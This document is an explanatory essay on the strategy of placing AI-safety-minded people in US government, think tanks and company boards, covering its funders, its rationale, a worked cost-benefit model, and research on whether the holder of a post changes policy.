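# Placing Safety-Minded People in Government and Other Influential Institutions

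## What the strategy is and who has pursued it

Placement means using money, training, introductions or advice to help a person get a job that involves making or preparing decisions. Since the late 2010s, a small group of foundations, non-profits and career advisers has used placement to bring safety-minded people into government offices and think tanks and onto company boards, mostly in the United States. Safety-minded people give high priority to preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as a system that escapes human control or helps somebody build a biological weapon. They may belong to any political party, and they can disagree about whether the government should regulate AI at all.

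Lobbyists, researchers and campaigners mostly try to persuade the people who make decisions. Placement is an attempt to influence the selection of those people. Whether it is a sensible use of money and careers depends on whether it matters who holds a post, whether outsiders can change who holds it, and what people give up by trying.

### Four ways to influence one decision

In late 2026, the US government could test AI models before their release only if the companies consented. The Commerce Department runs a testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *Senate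 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would go further, imposing a duty of care on AI firms and letting the government stop a release. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Someone who wants AI models tested before release could lobby by asking the negotiators or their staff to put a testing clause in the bill. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pushed for a related framework that would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

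Publishing research is slower and less direct. NIST announced that the testing centre is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. A researcher who knows how to measure uplift can send in evidence and hope the final text reflects it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that began at Yale in 2016, has submitted comments to US agencies since 2022 (GovAI, 2026).

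A public campaign tries to influence legislators through voters and the press. A photograph accompanying FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) shows Representative Don Beyer speaking in September 2026 at a lectern with a sign reading "Pro-Human Assembly 2026". The article reports on a letter in which members of both parties urged their leaders to act "before true catastrophes occur".

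Placement aims to influence who drafts a clause on AI testing and who runs the tests. The placing organisation finds a person who understands the subject and helps that person become a committee aide or agency official. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the Department of Commerce and the Senate Commerce Committee among past hosts for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that makes such placements. The department runs an AI testing centre, and the committee handles legislation on AI research and industry standards. Once in post, the person answers to the agency or the member of Congress, though people dispute how far that holds when an outside body pays the salary.

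Placement is not sharply separated from related activities. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced a class of fellows, some of whom will work on how the government evaluates frontier models, the most capable ones. Such a programme selects and supports people, as placement does, but its purpose is to produce policy proposals. Placement also overlaps with field-building, the broader work of increasing the number, skill and standing of people in a field. An open course on AI policy is field-building, and getting one of its graduates into a Senate office is both field-building and placement.

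### The posts and what they can do

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide for people choosing where to work, distinguishes formal power from informal power. Formal power is legal authority, for example to pass a law, spend money or regulate a company. Informal power is everything that influences the people who hold that authority, including expertise, coordination, control of the agenda and trust. Most of the posts that matter for placement carry more informal power than their titles suggest.

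Elected legislators vote on laws and budgets. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) considered text that would require the Commerce Secretary to set up an AI centre at NIST within 60 days of enactment. Without such a law, the Commerce Department can reshape its testing centre largely as it likes.

That power belongs to political appointees, who are chosen by the government of the day and usually leave when it does. The US executive branch has roughly 4,000 of them. They set an agency's direction. In June 2025, for example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the new body would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

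Career civil servants are hired on merit and normally stay when governments change. They run the tests, write the guidance and interpret the rules. Their informal power comes from knowing the subject better than their superiors do. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) points out that elected officials have to be generalists, so they rely on specialists for priorities and strategy as well as implementation.

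Legislative staffers brief members of Congress and often write the text that members vote on. Committee staff specialise and are usually more involved in legislation than personal staff, who serve one member and cover many subjects. Hardly anyone in a personal office has time to work only on AI. In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, advertised for an AI fellow. According to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is ...* (Irwin, 2026), this appeared to be the first time a House member had directly recruited someone to work only on AI.

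Think-tank researchers have no formal power, but they supply ideas to officials who lack the time to develop their own. A new administration also tends to fill political posts from think tanks that share its outlook. Company directors are outside government but have formal power within the firm. They can appoint or dismiss the chief executive, and a board could insist on safety tests that no law requires.

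An organisation chart therefore does not reliably show who makes the decisions. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the testing centre to the White House. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. By November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre was still officially an independent division of the Commerce Department.

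### The organisations

Much of the early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to Giving What We Can, an organisation that two philosophers at Oxford, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, started in 2009. People who join it pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare were typical causes.

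Effective altruism came to include AI as well as malaria because its members judge causes by how much good each dollar or working hour does. If people not yet born count too, a small cut in the chance of human extinction may be worth more than saving a great many lives today. "Longtermists", the part of the movement that gives top priority to protecting future generations, reason this way, and many of them came to see advanced AI as one of the gravest threats. Some went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hoping to make the technology safe from inside, and others turned to policy. The movement is still distinct from the AI safety field, since many effective altruists work on global health and many people who worry about AI have never been involved in effective altruism. By autumn 2026 the movement's critics included the Trump administration, which attacked it by name, and people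 who want AI development stopped, such as Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the main funder. Most of its money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Its first big project in Washington was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It granted CSET $55 million over five years in January 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*), and two more grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million. Jason Matheny, who had directed the US intelligence community's research organisation, led the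 centre. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who later sat on OpenAI's board, was its director of strategy.

CSET was to work mainly on analysis, but one of its stated goals was to prepare staff, students and others for "key roles within the policy community". The funder had no regulatory programme for them to carry out. One risk it listed for the grant was that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, might come too early and do harm.

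80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit that grew out of effective altruism, made the case for this strategy, and many of those who acted on it were its readers. Around 2017 it published an early statement of the strategy, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford. Brundage called the posts that put AI policy into practice "hugely influential" and wanted people who understood the issues to fill them. He could not yet tell which posts would matter, so he advised readers to gain experience, seek increasingly senior positions and take opportunities as they arose. Two years later 80,000 Hours made a fuller case for careers in US AI policy, drawing on conversations with senior officials, federal employees and congressional staffers. In a 2023 revision, it saw potential room for "hundreds of people".

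Open Philanthropy says it also began to support individuals directly in 2022, with a first class of 15 technology policy fellows. Horizon started the same year, and placement is its central activity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023) described Horizon's aim as a pipeline of "tech-savvy public servants". Horizon's fellowship arranges and pays for posts of one to two years in executive offices, Congress and think tanks. The call for applicants, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, asks for a "demonstrated interest in emerging technology", which is broader than worry about catastrophe, so fellows may or may not be safety-minded.

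The government AI institutes in Britain and the United States are themselves employers. Both began in 2023 as AI safety institutes and have since dropped "safety" from their names. Their staff choose what to test for and how, which makes jobs there attractive to people who care about those choices. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* mentions CAISI, the American institute, among the places where graduates of an AI governance course it recommends have found work. The institute was renamed CAISSI after an executive order of September 2026 directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Some agencies have kept the old term, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIST's own web pages still use both CAISI and CAISSI.

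### Chronology

- Around 2017: Brundage's guide urges people who understand AI to seek government posts. Open Philanthropy reportedly gives OpenAI $30 million.
- January 2019: Open Philanthropy makes the grant that launches CSET. Later that year 80,000 Hours publishes its case for careers in US AI policy.
- 2022: Open Philanthropy's first technology policy fellows start work in Washington. Horizon begins.
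- November 2023: Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes. OpenAI's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- February 2025: Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US institute becomes CAISI.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- September 2026: Senate negotiators work on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Trump administration officials attack effective altruism. The president orders agencies to say "superintelligence".
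- October 2026: CAISI now appears as CAISSI. News reports describe a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House.
- November 2026: The Associated Press reports that CAISSI staff answer informally to a White House office. GovAI announces a permanent Washington office and two new talent programmes.
- December 2026: The president defends the new term, while some agencies go on writing "AI".

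## The argument for changing who decides

If Congress passed the Senate draft bill on AI testing, somebody in the Commerce Department would still have to choose which models to test first and what result should stop a release. Supporters of placement think choices like these matter enough to build a career around.

Their argument has four further steps. Powerful officials rely on staff they trust. People who have held a view for a whole career seldom give it up. Chances to change policy open suddenly, and people already inside an institution are best placed to use them. Carrying out a policy often matters more than thinking of it. Anyone who accepts these steps may conclude that helping a well-informed person get a position where decisions are made (selection) will do more than sending another report to the people who already hold those positions (persuasion). Some of the steps have much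 better support than others.

### Discretion and trust

80,000 Hours once tried to estimate how much spending each political appointee influences. It divided the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year by the number of appointees and got roughly $425 million per appointee. That is an upper bound at best, since an appointee, a deputy and the deputy's staff cannot all control the same dollar. Its interviews with mid-level and senior federal employees are more informative, although nobody checked their accounts. Most could describe a large benefit they had brought about, but they said they had more often stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm. If that is typical, much of the good a placed person does will be invisible, and a funder will struggle to tell which placements are useful.

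Members of Congress exercise much of their discretion through aides. A House member may employ up to 18 full-time staff, and some Senate offices and committees have dozens. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) review earlier research on these aides in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*. Michael Malbin, who did fieldwork in Congress in the 1970s, found that some aides faithfully stood in for their members, while many others shaped legislation on their own initiative. More recently, Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan found that members who exchange a greater number of senior staff behave more alike than their other characteristics would predict.

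None of this proves that aides change members' minds. Members have good reason to hire people who share their priorities, as Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues point out, so an aide and a member may agree because the member hired someone who already agreed. This matters for placement because if a senator hires only like-minded people, a placed aide adds knowledge and working hours but doesn't change the senator's priorities.

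### Why lobbyists talk to their friends

Research on lobbying gives the best theoretical support for the claim that officials' beliefs are hard to shift. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if their job were persuasion. Vote buying is not a convincing explanation either, because the sums involved seem too small. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites an analysis of two farm bills in which farm groups apparently won votes with extra contributions of only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990.

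Their own explanation is that lobbying is mostly a form of help. A legislator cares about many issues, has few staff and can make progress on an issue only by working at it. A lobbyist specialises, and can bring an ally some analysis, a draft amendment or a count of likely votes. The ally can then do more about something they both want, without the lobbyist having changed the ally's mind.

Hall and Deardorff explain this with the economics of a household budget. One axis of a graph shows progress on the lobbyist's issue, and the other shows progress on all other issues. A budget line marks the combinations that the office can achieve with its limited hours. Indifference curves join the combinations that the legislator values equally, and the office does best where the budget line just touches the highest curve it can reach. A lobbyist's help moves the budget line, whereas persuasion would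 move the curves.

How much the lobbyist gains depends on the kind of help. Material for a speech the legislator already planned to give works as a simple grant, freeing some hours that the office may spend mostly on other things. An idea for an amendment works more like a matching grant, because the office must add its own staff time to use it. That draws effort towards the lobbyist's issue, sometimes at the expense of others.

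On this theory, trying to change a legislator's mind makes sense only when the legislator has a weak preference, a public vote will probably settle the matter, and the result is in doubt. Hall and Deardorff think these conditions rarely occur together. Most legislators have several reasons for their position, and removing one is not enough to change it.

Supporters of placement can go further and argue that if outside help only multiplies the efforts of officials who already agree, the number of such officials limits what help can achieve, and placement can raise that number. Hall and Deardorff do not draw this conclusion, and their theory also supports the more modest one of finding and helping allies who are already in office. Many congressional fellowships do this. A fellow who works for a willing senator at someone else's expense is close to a textbook legislative subsidy. The senator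 may do little more on AI than before if the fellow takes over the AI portfolio and the aide who used to cover it goes back to farm policy, but may do a great deal more if the fellow's draft bill needs the attention of the senator's best lawyer.

The claim that legislators' beliefs are hard to change is weaker for AI than for taxes or abortion. Hall and Deardorff consider legislators open to persuasion when they have invested little in a subject, and few people have worked on AI long enough to form fixed views. The claim should grow stronger as politicians take public positions on AI.

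### Policy windows and what follows them

A policy window is a short period in which a change that is usually out of reach becomes possible. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as an account of how governments make policy when people can reasonably see the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon separated three "streams" of activity: the problems that people notice, the solutions that specialists develop, and politics, including elections and the national mood. The streams mostly run separately, but during a window somebody may be able to join them.

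The streams move at different speeds. Cairney (2018) explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that attention can jump to a new problem almost at once, while a major proposal may need years or decades of criticism and revision before enough specialists accept it. When the window opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch," so successful advocates have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

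Some windows for changing policy have been very short. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush ordered new financial sanctions within 12 days, and Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, in about six weeks. 80,000 Hours also gives the example of COVID-19, when people who had worked on biosecurity for years became trusted advisers almost overnight, too soon for anyone who began retraining in March 2020 to do the same.

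Preparation clearly helps, but it may not have to happen inside government. Kingdon's advocates wait "in and around government", which could mean at a think tank. An official post also doesn't guarantee influence. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968), who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described specialists losing influence just when their subject became urgent. As Vietnam grew more sensitive, decisions moved up to cabinet secretaries and presidential assistants, who skimmed briefing papers in limousines and sometimes considered the papers too secret for the specialists to check. In an AI emergency that went the same way, the best-placed person might be a trusted generalist's aide, and the government's leading expert on model testing might be left out.

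Cairney cites research on Canada suggesting that elections are the most frequent source of policy windows, which makes them easier to plan for than disasters. But a change of government removes political appointees, so an organisation that has placed all its people with one party may lose them just as the window opens.

A window of opportunity can also pass and leave only a good intention. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, examines why some ideas reach a government's agenda but never become policy. Others become policy in name only. In Britain, ministers in several governments warmly supported "prevention", meaning helping people earlier so that they would need fewer public services later. According to Cairney, the idea often proved too vague to put into practice. Most countries signed up to the same package of tobacco controls under a World Health Organization convention,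 but some have carried out almost none of it.

These cases support the claim that implementation matters, and they suggest that specialists would be most useful where a law or order is vague. But skilled implementation cannot make up for missing authority. As long as AI companies are free to refuse a government test, a better test protects the public only from companies that agree to take it.

### A worked model

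A simple formula helps to show what the argument depends on:

**Net change in the chance of a better decision = (expected number of placed people in a relevant post × the shift each produces compared with the likely alternative) − (chance of public backlash × the damage it does)**

Backlash here means that voters or politicians learn of the effort, come to see AI safety as a rich donor's project, and turn against it. All the numbers below are invented.

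Suppose an organisation supports 20 fellows, and each has a 5% chance of holding a relevant post when an important decision comes up. The expected number in post is 20 × 0.05, or one. Suppose that this person raises the chance of a better decision by 10 percentage points, and that a backlash would lower it by 20. The strategy breaks even if the chance of a backlash is 50%, because the expected loss is then 20 × 0.5, or 10 points. If the chance is 25%, the expected net gain is 5 points.

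The result depends heavily on replaceability, meaning what the person who would otherwise have held the post would have done. In the table, only this alternative candidate changes. The chance of a better decision with the placed person in post stays at 60%, and the chance of backlash stays at 25%.

| Who would otherwise have the post | Chance of a better decision with that person | Shift from placement | Net change | Chance of backlash at which the strategy breaks even |
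|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generalist with little interest in AI | 50% | +10 points | +5 points | 50% |
| A capable specialist | 58% | +2 points | −3 points | 10% |
| Someone with better judgement | 65% | −5 points | −10 points | None: it loses anyway |
| An opponent of any safety testing | 40% | +20 points | +15 points | 100% |

The fellow is equally good in every row, so a programme could choose excellent people and still achieve nothing, or do harm, if it helped them into posts that other excellent people would have filled. Its best opportunities are posts that would otherwise stay empty or go to someone who does not know the subject.

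80,000 Hours reported that senior people in government had trouble finding staff who understood AI, which suggests that the top row is closest to the truth. In the same article, it said it didn't know how much better someone concerned about AI's long-term effects would decide than "a typical talented government employee". Its evidence of a shortage dates from 2023 at the latest, and the second row becomes more likely as more qualified people apply for such jobs.

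The 5% is just as open to question. 80,000 Hours guessed that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role. It wanted at least 20 senior people who understood advanced AI, so it concluded that perhaps 200 should start on this career path. Using 10% in the model doubles the expected number in post to two, and a backlash would then cancel the gain only if it were certain to happen. But reaching a senior job at some point in a career is much easier than holding the relevant job in the month it matters. 80,000 Hours expected the median person on this path to have little social impact, and based its recommendation on the rare cases in which someone has a large impact.

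The formula also counts two people in post as twice as good as one. If the fellows' chances are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 gets a post and a 26% chance that two or more do. If anyone after the first adds nothing, the expected gain drops from 10 points to 6.4, and the strategy breaks even at a 32% chance of backlash. The chance of backlash probably also varies with the programme's size and openness. Two hundred fellows attract more notice than twenty, and press coverage is a greater risk for a programme that hides its funding than for one that publishes it.

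Finally, a positive result does not show that placement is the best use of anyone's time, since the fellows could have done something else. 80,000 Hours advised readers in 2023 to prefer a policy job at a leading AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington.

### Whether insiders stay the same

Every version of the model assumes that people keep their own judgement after they take office. But a young adviser may join an agency hoping to change it and end up thinking like everyone else there. Political scientists call this socialisation. Several have studied it in the European Commission, the European Union's executive, whose officials have to put Europe's interests ahead of their own countries'.

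Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, surveyed the Commission's top permanent officials in 1996 and 2002 and found that working there did little to change their views. This is encouraging for placement because it suggests that people bring their convictions with them. However, Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018), in *Do International Institutions Matter?*, found that the Commission did influence its officials' values, and that the strength of the effect depended partly on their age when they joined. Their data were better suited to the question. Most earlier researchers had compared longer-serving and newer officials at a single point in time, so they could not tell whether the veterans had changed or had always been different. Murdoch and colleagues compared the same individuals' answers from 2008 and 2014, and also used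 reorganisations that had disrupted some officials' working lives but not others'.

Murdoch and colleagues had expected age to matter because people's values are probably most malleable early in life. This makes it hard for supporters of placement to argue both that senior officials are too set in their ways to persuade and that a 26-year-old fellow will spend years in an office without absorbing its outlook.

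They can reply that the surveys measured attitudes to international cooperation, and that someone can adopt an agency's outlook and still tell a sound safety test from a poor one. Most fellowships are also far shorter than the six years between the surveys. But the largest benefits are supposed to come later, once former fellows have risen to senior posts in an institution, and by then they will have had plenty of time to absorb its outlook. If socialisation halved the 10-point shift in the model, the strategy would break even at a 25% chance of backlash instead of 50%.

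People can also keep their views but stop expressing them. Thomson called this the "effectiveness" trap. Officials who object too often lose influence, so they stay quiet now to preserve it for later, when the same reasoning applies again. Colleagues can also neutralize open dissent by giving the dissenter a set role. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, became the house devil's advocate on Vietnam. His colleagues heard him out and felt better for it, but the war still grew. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Doubters also got the job of calming the war's critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with the region since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations.

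AI could have an equivalent, a respected safety specialist whose main duty is to reassure other safety specialists. Thomson allowed that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier, and an official who resigns gives up even a small chance of preventing something bad. That reply is fair for any single decision but less convincing for a whole career, because placement asks people to do the thing that creates the trap. 80,000 Hours tells newcomers to collect experience, contacts and credibility and to "cash out" later. After ten years of protecting their contacts and credibility, they may find it hard to risk them.

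Even a person who speaks up has to follow instructions. 80,000 Hours tells its readers that White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever their own views. An administration that opposes compulsory testing will not introduce it just because a fellow wants it. Supporters reply that superiors seldom settle the details and often ask specialists what the aims should be. They are probably right, but the more freedom a placed official has to depart from what elected leaders would have chosen, the stronger the complaint that nobody voted for the result.

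### Mistakes and rivals

People placed in influential posts may also be wrong about which policy is safe. 80,000 Hours accepts that some kinds of government involvement could make companies or countries race harder and take less care, and Open Philanthropy had a similar worry about early regulation when it funded CSET. Experts can be wrong too. The strategists and social scientists who joined the Kennedy administration were eager to try out their theories of counter-guerrilla warfare, and they were in the right posts at the right time to do so. Thomson thought their enthusiasm helped to deepen the American commitment in Vietnam.

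A programme can guard against this by choosing people for their judgement rather than their support for a particular bill. Its fellows will then disagree with one another, so they are less likely to all push the same mistake. Their disagreement also makes the average shift smaller, since a fellow who wants licences for AI developers will partly offset one who opposes them.

Rivals could have the same effect. AI companies and their investors can pay for fellowships too, and they have more money. If each side places 20 people, both may end up where they started. Research on lobbying offers some reassurance. Hall and Deardorff expect little direct competition between lobbyists, because each side helps its own allies and leaves the other side's alone. But placement is more competitive than lobbying in one respect, because a job usually has only one holder, while a legislator can take help from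 many groups.

The usual reply is that rivals will place their people anyway, so holding back would leave them the posts. The bottom row of the table shows how valuable a placement can be when the alternative is a committed opponent. But this reply depends on the assumption that rivals' efforts are unaffected by one's own. If a visible safety fellowship leads an industry group to start a larger one, the model should count the larger fellowship against the first, alongside the backlash.

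### The democratic objection

Voters choose a senator but not the senator's aides, let alone the foundation that pays one of them. If private money can put people into government offices, and those people change what the government does, then a donor has altered public policy without winning an election or an argument. Sincere fear of a catastrophe does not answer this objection, because almost every group that seeks influence believes its cause is urgent, and a democracy is supposed to let voters judge between them.

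Malbin called congressional staff "unelected representatives", but there is reason to doubt how well they represent constituents. In August 2016 Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed 101 senior aides about five issues, including gun control and the minimum wage, and compared the aides' estimates of opinion in their districts or states with polling. About 80% said that constituents' opinions were very or extremely important to the advice they gave, but the aides misjudged those opinions on all five issues. Aides whose own views differed from their constituents' were less accurate, as were those with more contact with businesses and conservative groups. In a part of the survey designed so that no aide had to admit it individually, about 45% indicated that they had changed their opinion of legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution.

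Fewer than one in ten of the aides the researchers approached took part, and the survey measured aides' beliefs, not their effect on legislation. Still, it gives a reason for caution, because someone who went into government out of an unusual concern about AI may easily overestimate how many constituents share it.

The objection applies to much more than placement. Political appointees regularly come from companies, universities and think tanks. Parties find jobs for people who worked on their campaigns. Congressional aides learn from lobbyists, and many hope to become lobbyists, which gives them a reason to please a future employer. Kirshenbaum interviewed 26 current and former senior aides for *Left out of the Room Where it Happens*, and four mentioned that they did not belong to the party of the member they had last worked for. A fellow with a foundation's stipend and a strong interest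 in AI joins an office where staff already have outside loyalties. The member can ignore the fellow's advice or end the arrangement, and voters can remove the member.

Low pay in Congress makes it easiest for people with family money to stay long enough to become influential. In 22 of Kirshenbaum's 26 interviews, people raised the difficulty of working there without being asked, and more than half of those 22 talked about money. One had earned $18,000 a year in a Senate office at the age of 21 while working another 25 hours a week in a clothes shop. According to a 2022 report that Kirshenbaum cites, 70% of staff assistants, a junior grade, earned less than a living wage in Washington. A paid fellowship can help people without family money enter, but only if its organisers look for them. A programme that recruits mainly from elite graduate schools may replace one narrow group with another.

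Placement differs from an ordinary hire in two ways. First, when a committee recruits a lawyer from a trade association, the public pays the lawyer from then on, but an outside body may keep paying a fellow throughout the fellow's time in office and may also help decide what the fellow does next. Second, a single large funder can support dozens of people who share one concern, whereas companies and parties send people into government for many different purposes. Critics have objected to particular funders of AI fellowships on grounds like these.

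Disclosure would answer part of the objection, as would rules that let the office choose its fellow and forbid the funder to give instructions. Neither would deal with the inequality that Hall and Deardorff identify in lobbying. When a group helps a legislator who already agrees with it, the legislator has done nothing wrong and may feel grateful. But legislators as a whole end up working harder for causes whose backers can afford to help them. Billionaires can pay for fellows in Congress to work on their concerns about AI, which voters without a wealthy backer cannot do.

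## Experiments on whether the office-holder matters

The complaint about billionaire-funded fellows matters only if the fellows change what a government does, and nobody has tested whether they do in AI safety. A proper test would use a lottery to choose which offices get safety-minded people, then compare what the offices with and without them did. Without a lottery, the comparison is misleading because a senator who takes on an AI specialist was probably already interested in AI.

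Researchers have found situations close to random assignment for other kinds of office-holder. India reserves some village posts for women by an arbitrary rule, national leaders die unexpectedly, and some elections to Congress end in near ties. Other researchers have tried to change the minds of sitting officials.

### Village councils in India

In 1993 an amendment to India's constitution required the states to give village councils more control over spending and to reserve a third of council headships for women. Officials ranked the councils by an old serial number and reserved every third one, so the reserved councils did not differ systematically from the others. Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, studied 265 councils in two districts, one in West Bengal and one in Rajasthan. Almost all the heads of unreserved councils were men.

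The researchers asked groups of villagers to map their wells, roads and schools and to say what the council had built or repaired in the past two years. They also recorded the requests that men and women had brought to the council. In both districts, women, who fetch the water, asked about drinking water more often than men did. Women also asked for roads more often than men in West Bengal, where women did much of the paid road work, but men asked for them more often in Rajasthan, where men travelled to look for work.

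Spending followed the same pattern. In West Bengal, villages with a reserved headship had an average of 23.8 new or repaired drinking-water facilities, compared with 14.7 in other villages. In Rajasthan, the averages were 7.3 and 4.7. Roads were better under women heads in West Bengal but worse in Rajasthan, which would be hard to explain if women were simply more diligent or honest. The sizes of these differences are uncertain, and the true difference in water facilities in West Bengal could plausibly be anything from 1 to 17.

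The women were also poorer than male heads, had less schooling and were newer to politics, and 43% of them had help from their husbands. Chattopadhyay and Duflo used other parts of the reservation scheme to check whether these differences explained the result. Some male heads were new to the job too, because the scheme had barred their predecessors from standing again. The women still provided 8.4 more water facilities than these men, although the smaller sample made this estimate less certain.

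Women heads spent more on the things that women across the district tended to want, apparently because they wanted those things themselves. They were not especially responsive to what women in their particular village had asked for. This is about as pure a case of selection as anyone has measured, because the decisions changed when someone with different preferences took the post.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo describe such decisions with a simple model:

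**Policy = α × the office-holder's preference + (1 − α) × the preference of the local elite**

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, represents the office-holder's freedom to decide. If the elite's preference stays the same, replacing the office-holder shifts policy by α times the difference between the two people's preferences. A new person therefore changes little if the job carries little freedom or if the previous holder wanted much the same thing. Although an Indian council decides by majority vote, its head has a good deal of freedom as the only member with a full-time appointment. A junior fellow in Congress has far less freedom.

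### National leaders and members of Congress

It is hard to prove that a president or prime minister matters, because voters and coup plotters tend to remove leaders when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which may result from a country's troubles. For each death, they compared economic growth in the years before and after and tested whether the change was unusually large for that country.

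"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) found that economic growth often changed after a national leader died in office. It estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, enough to make an economy about 16% larger after a decade. But the effect came from autocracies, and was strongest where the ruler faced the fewest constraints. When the leader of a democracy died, growth did not detectably change. Among policies, monetary policy changed most clearly, while the evidence on taxes, spending and trade was ambiguous at best.

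In their model, replaceability is the correlation ρ between the quality of one leader and the next. If θ is the effect of a leader's quality on growth and σ² is the variance of quality among leaders, a change of leader adds 2θ²σ²(1 − ρ) to the variance of the change in growth. When ρ is close to 1, each leader is replaced by someone similar, and the researchers will find no effect however much leaders matter. This may partly explain the result in democracies, where a dead leader's successor often comes from the same party. For the same reason, a fellowship that helps one good candidate get a job ahead of a very similar one makes little difference.

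Showing that leaders matter in general is also easier than identifying which ones did. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. A funder trying to work out which of its fellows made a difference faces the same problem with less data.

Growth is a demanding test because a leader can change many policies without affecting it. Politicians have more direct control over their votes in a legislature. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) used US House voting records from 1946 to 1995 in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* to test whether representatives moderate their positions when they fear losing an election.

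"Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?" studies elections so close that the winner was effectively random. The winning party has an advantage in the next election because it already holds the seat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow Democratic win makes a Democratic win in the next election 50 percentage points more likely, and that Democrats and Republicans differ by 40 points on a 100-point scale of liberal voting. The change in who wins would by itself make the district's later voting record 20 points more liberal on average. Any difference beyond 20 points would mean that representatives were also adjusting their votes to their electoral strength.

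Lee and colleagues found that voters influenced policy by choosing between two candidates with fixed positions, and that the threat of defeat did not push either candidate towards the centre. Button (2018) got the same result in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, using newer methods and data up to the 2012 election.

*How Do Voters Matter?* provides evidence on the other side, using the redrawing of district boundaries in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, which gave some representatives a more Democratic or more Republican electorate. Districts that became more Democratic were more likely to elect a Democrat, but individual representatives also changed how they voted. Representatives may find a new electorate harder to ignore than a narrow margin in the last race. Either way, who represents a district greatly affects how its vote is cast, mainly because the two parties are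 so far apart. Two applicants for an AI job in the same senator's office will usually differ much less.

### Officials who disagree with the president

Most placed people work for someone who may not share their aims. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, measured how this affects career officials. They matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, which show whether an official belongs to the president's party. Political appointees changed with the president but career civil servants did not, so at any time a large share of them were working for a president of the other party.

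The researchers tested whether disagreeing with the president politically affected the work of procurement officers, who oversee government contracts. When the presidency changes hands, the same officer goes from agreeing with the president to disagreeing, or the reverse. Comparing each officer's work under different presidents rules out the explanation that one party attracts better officials. Contracts had larger cost overruns and longer delays when the officer and the president were on opposite sides.

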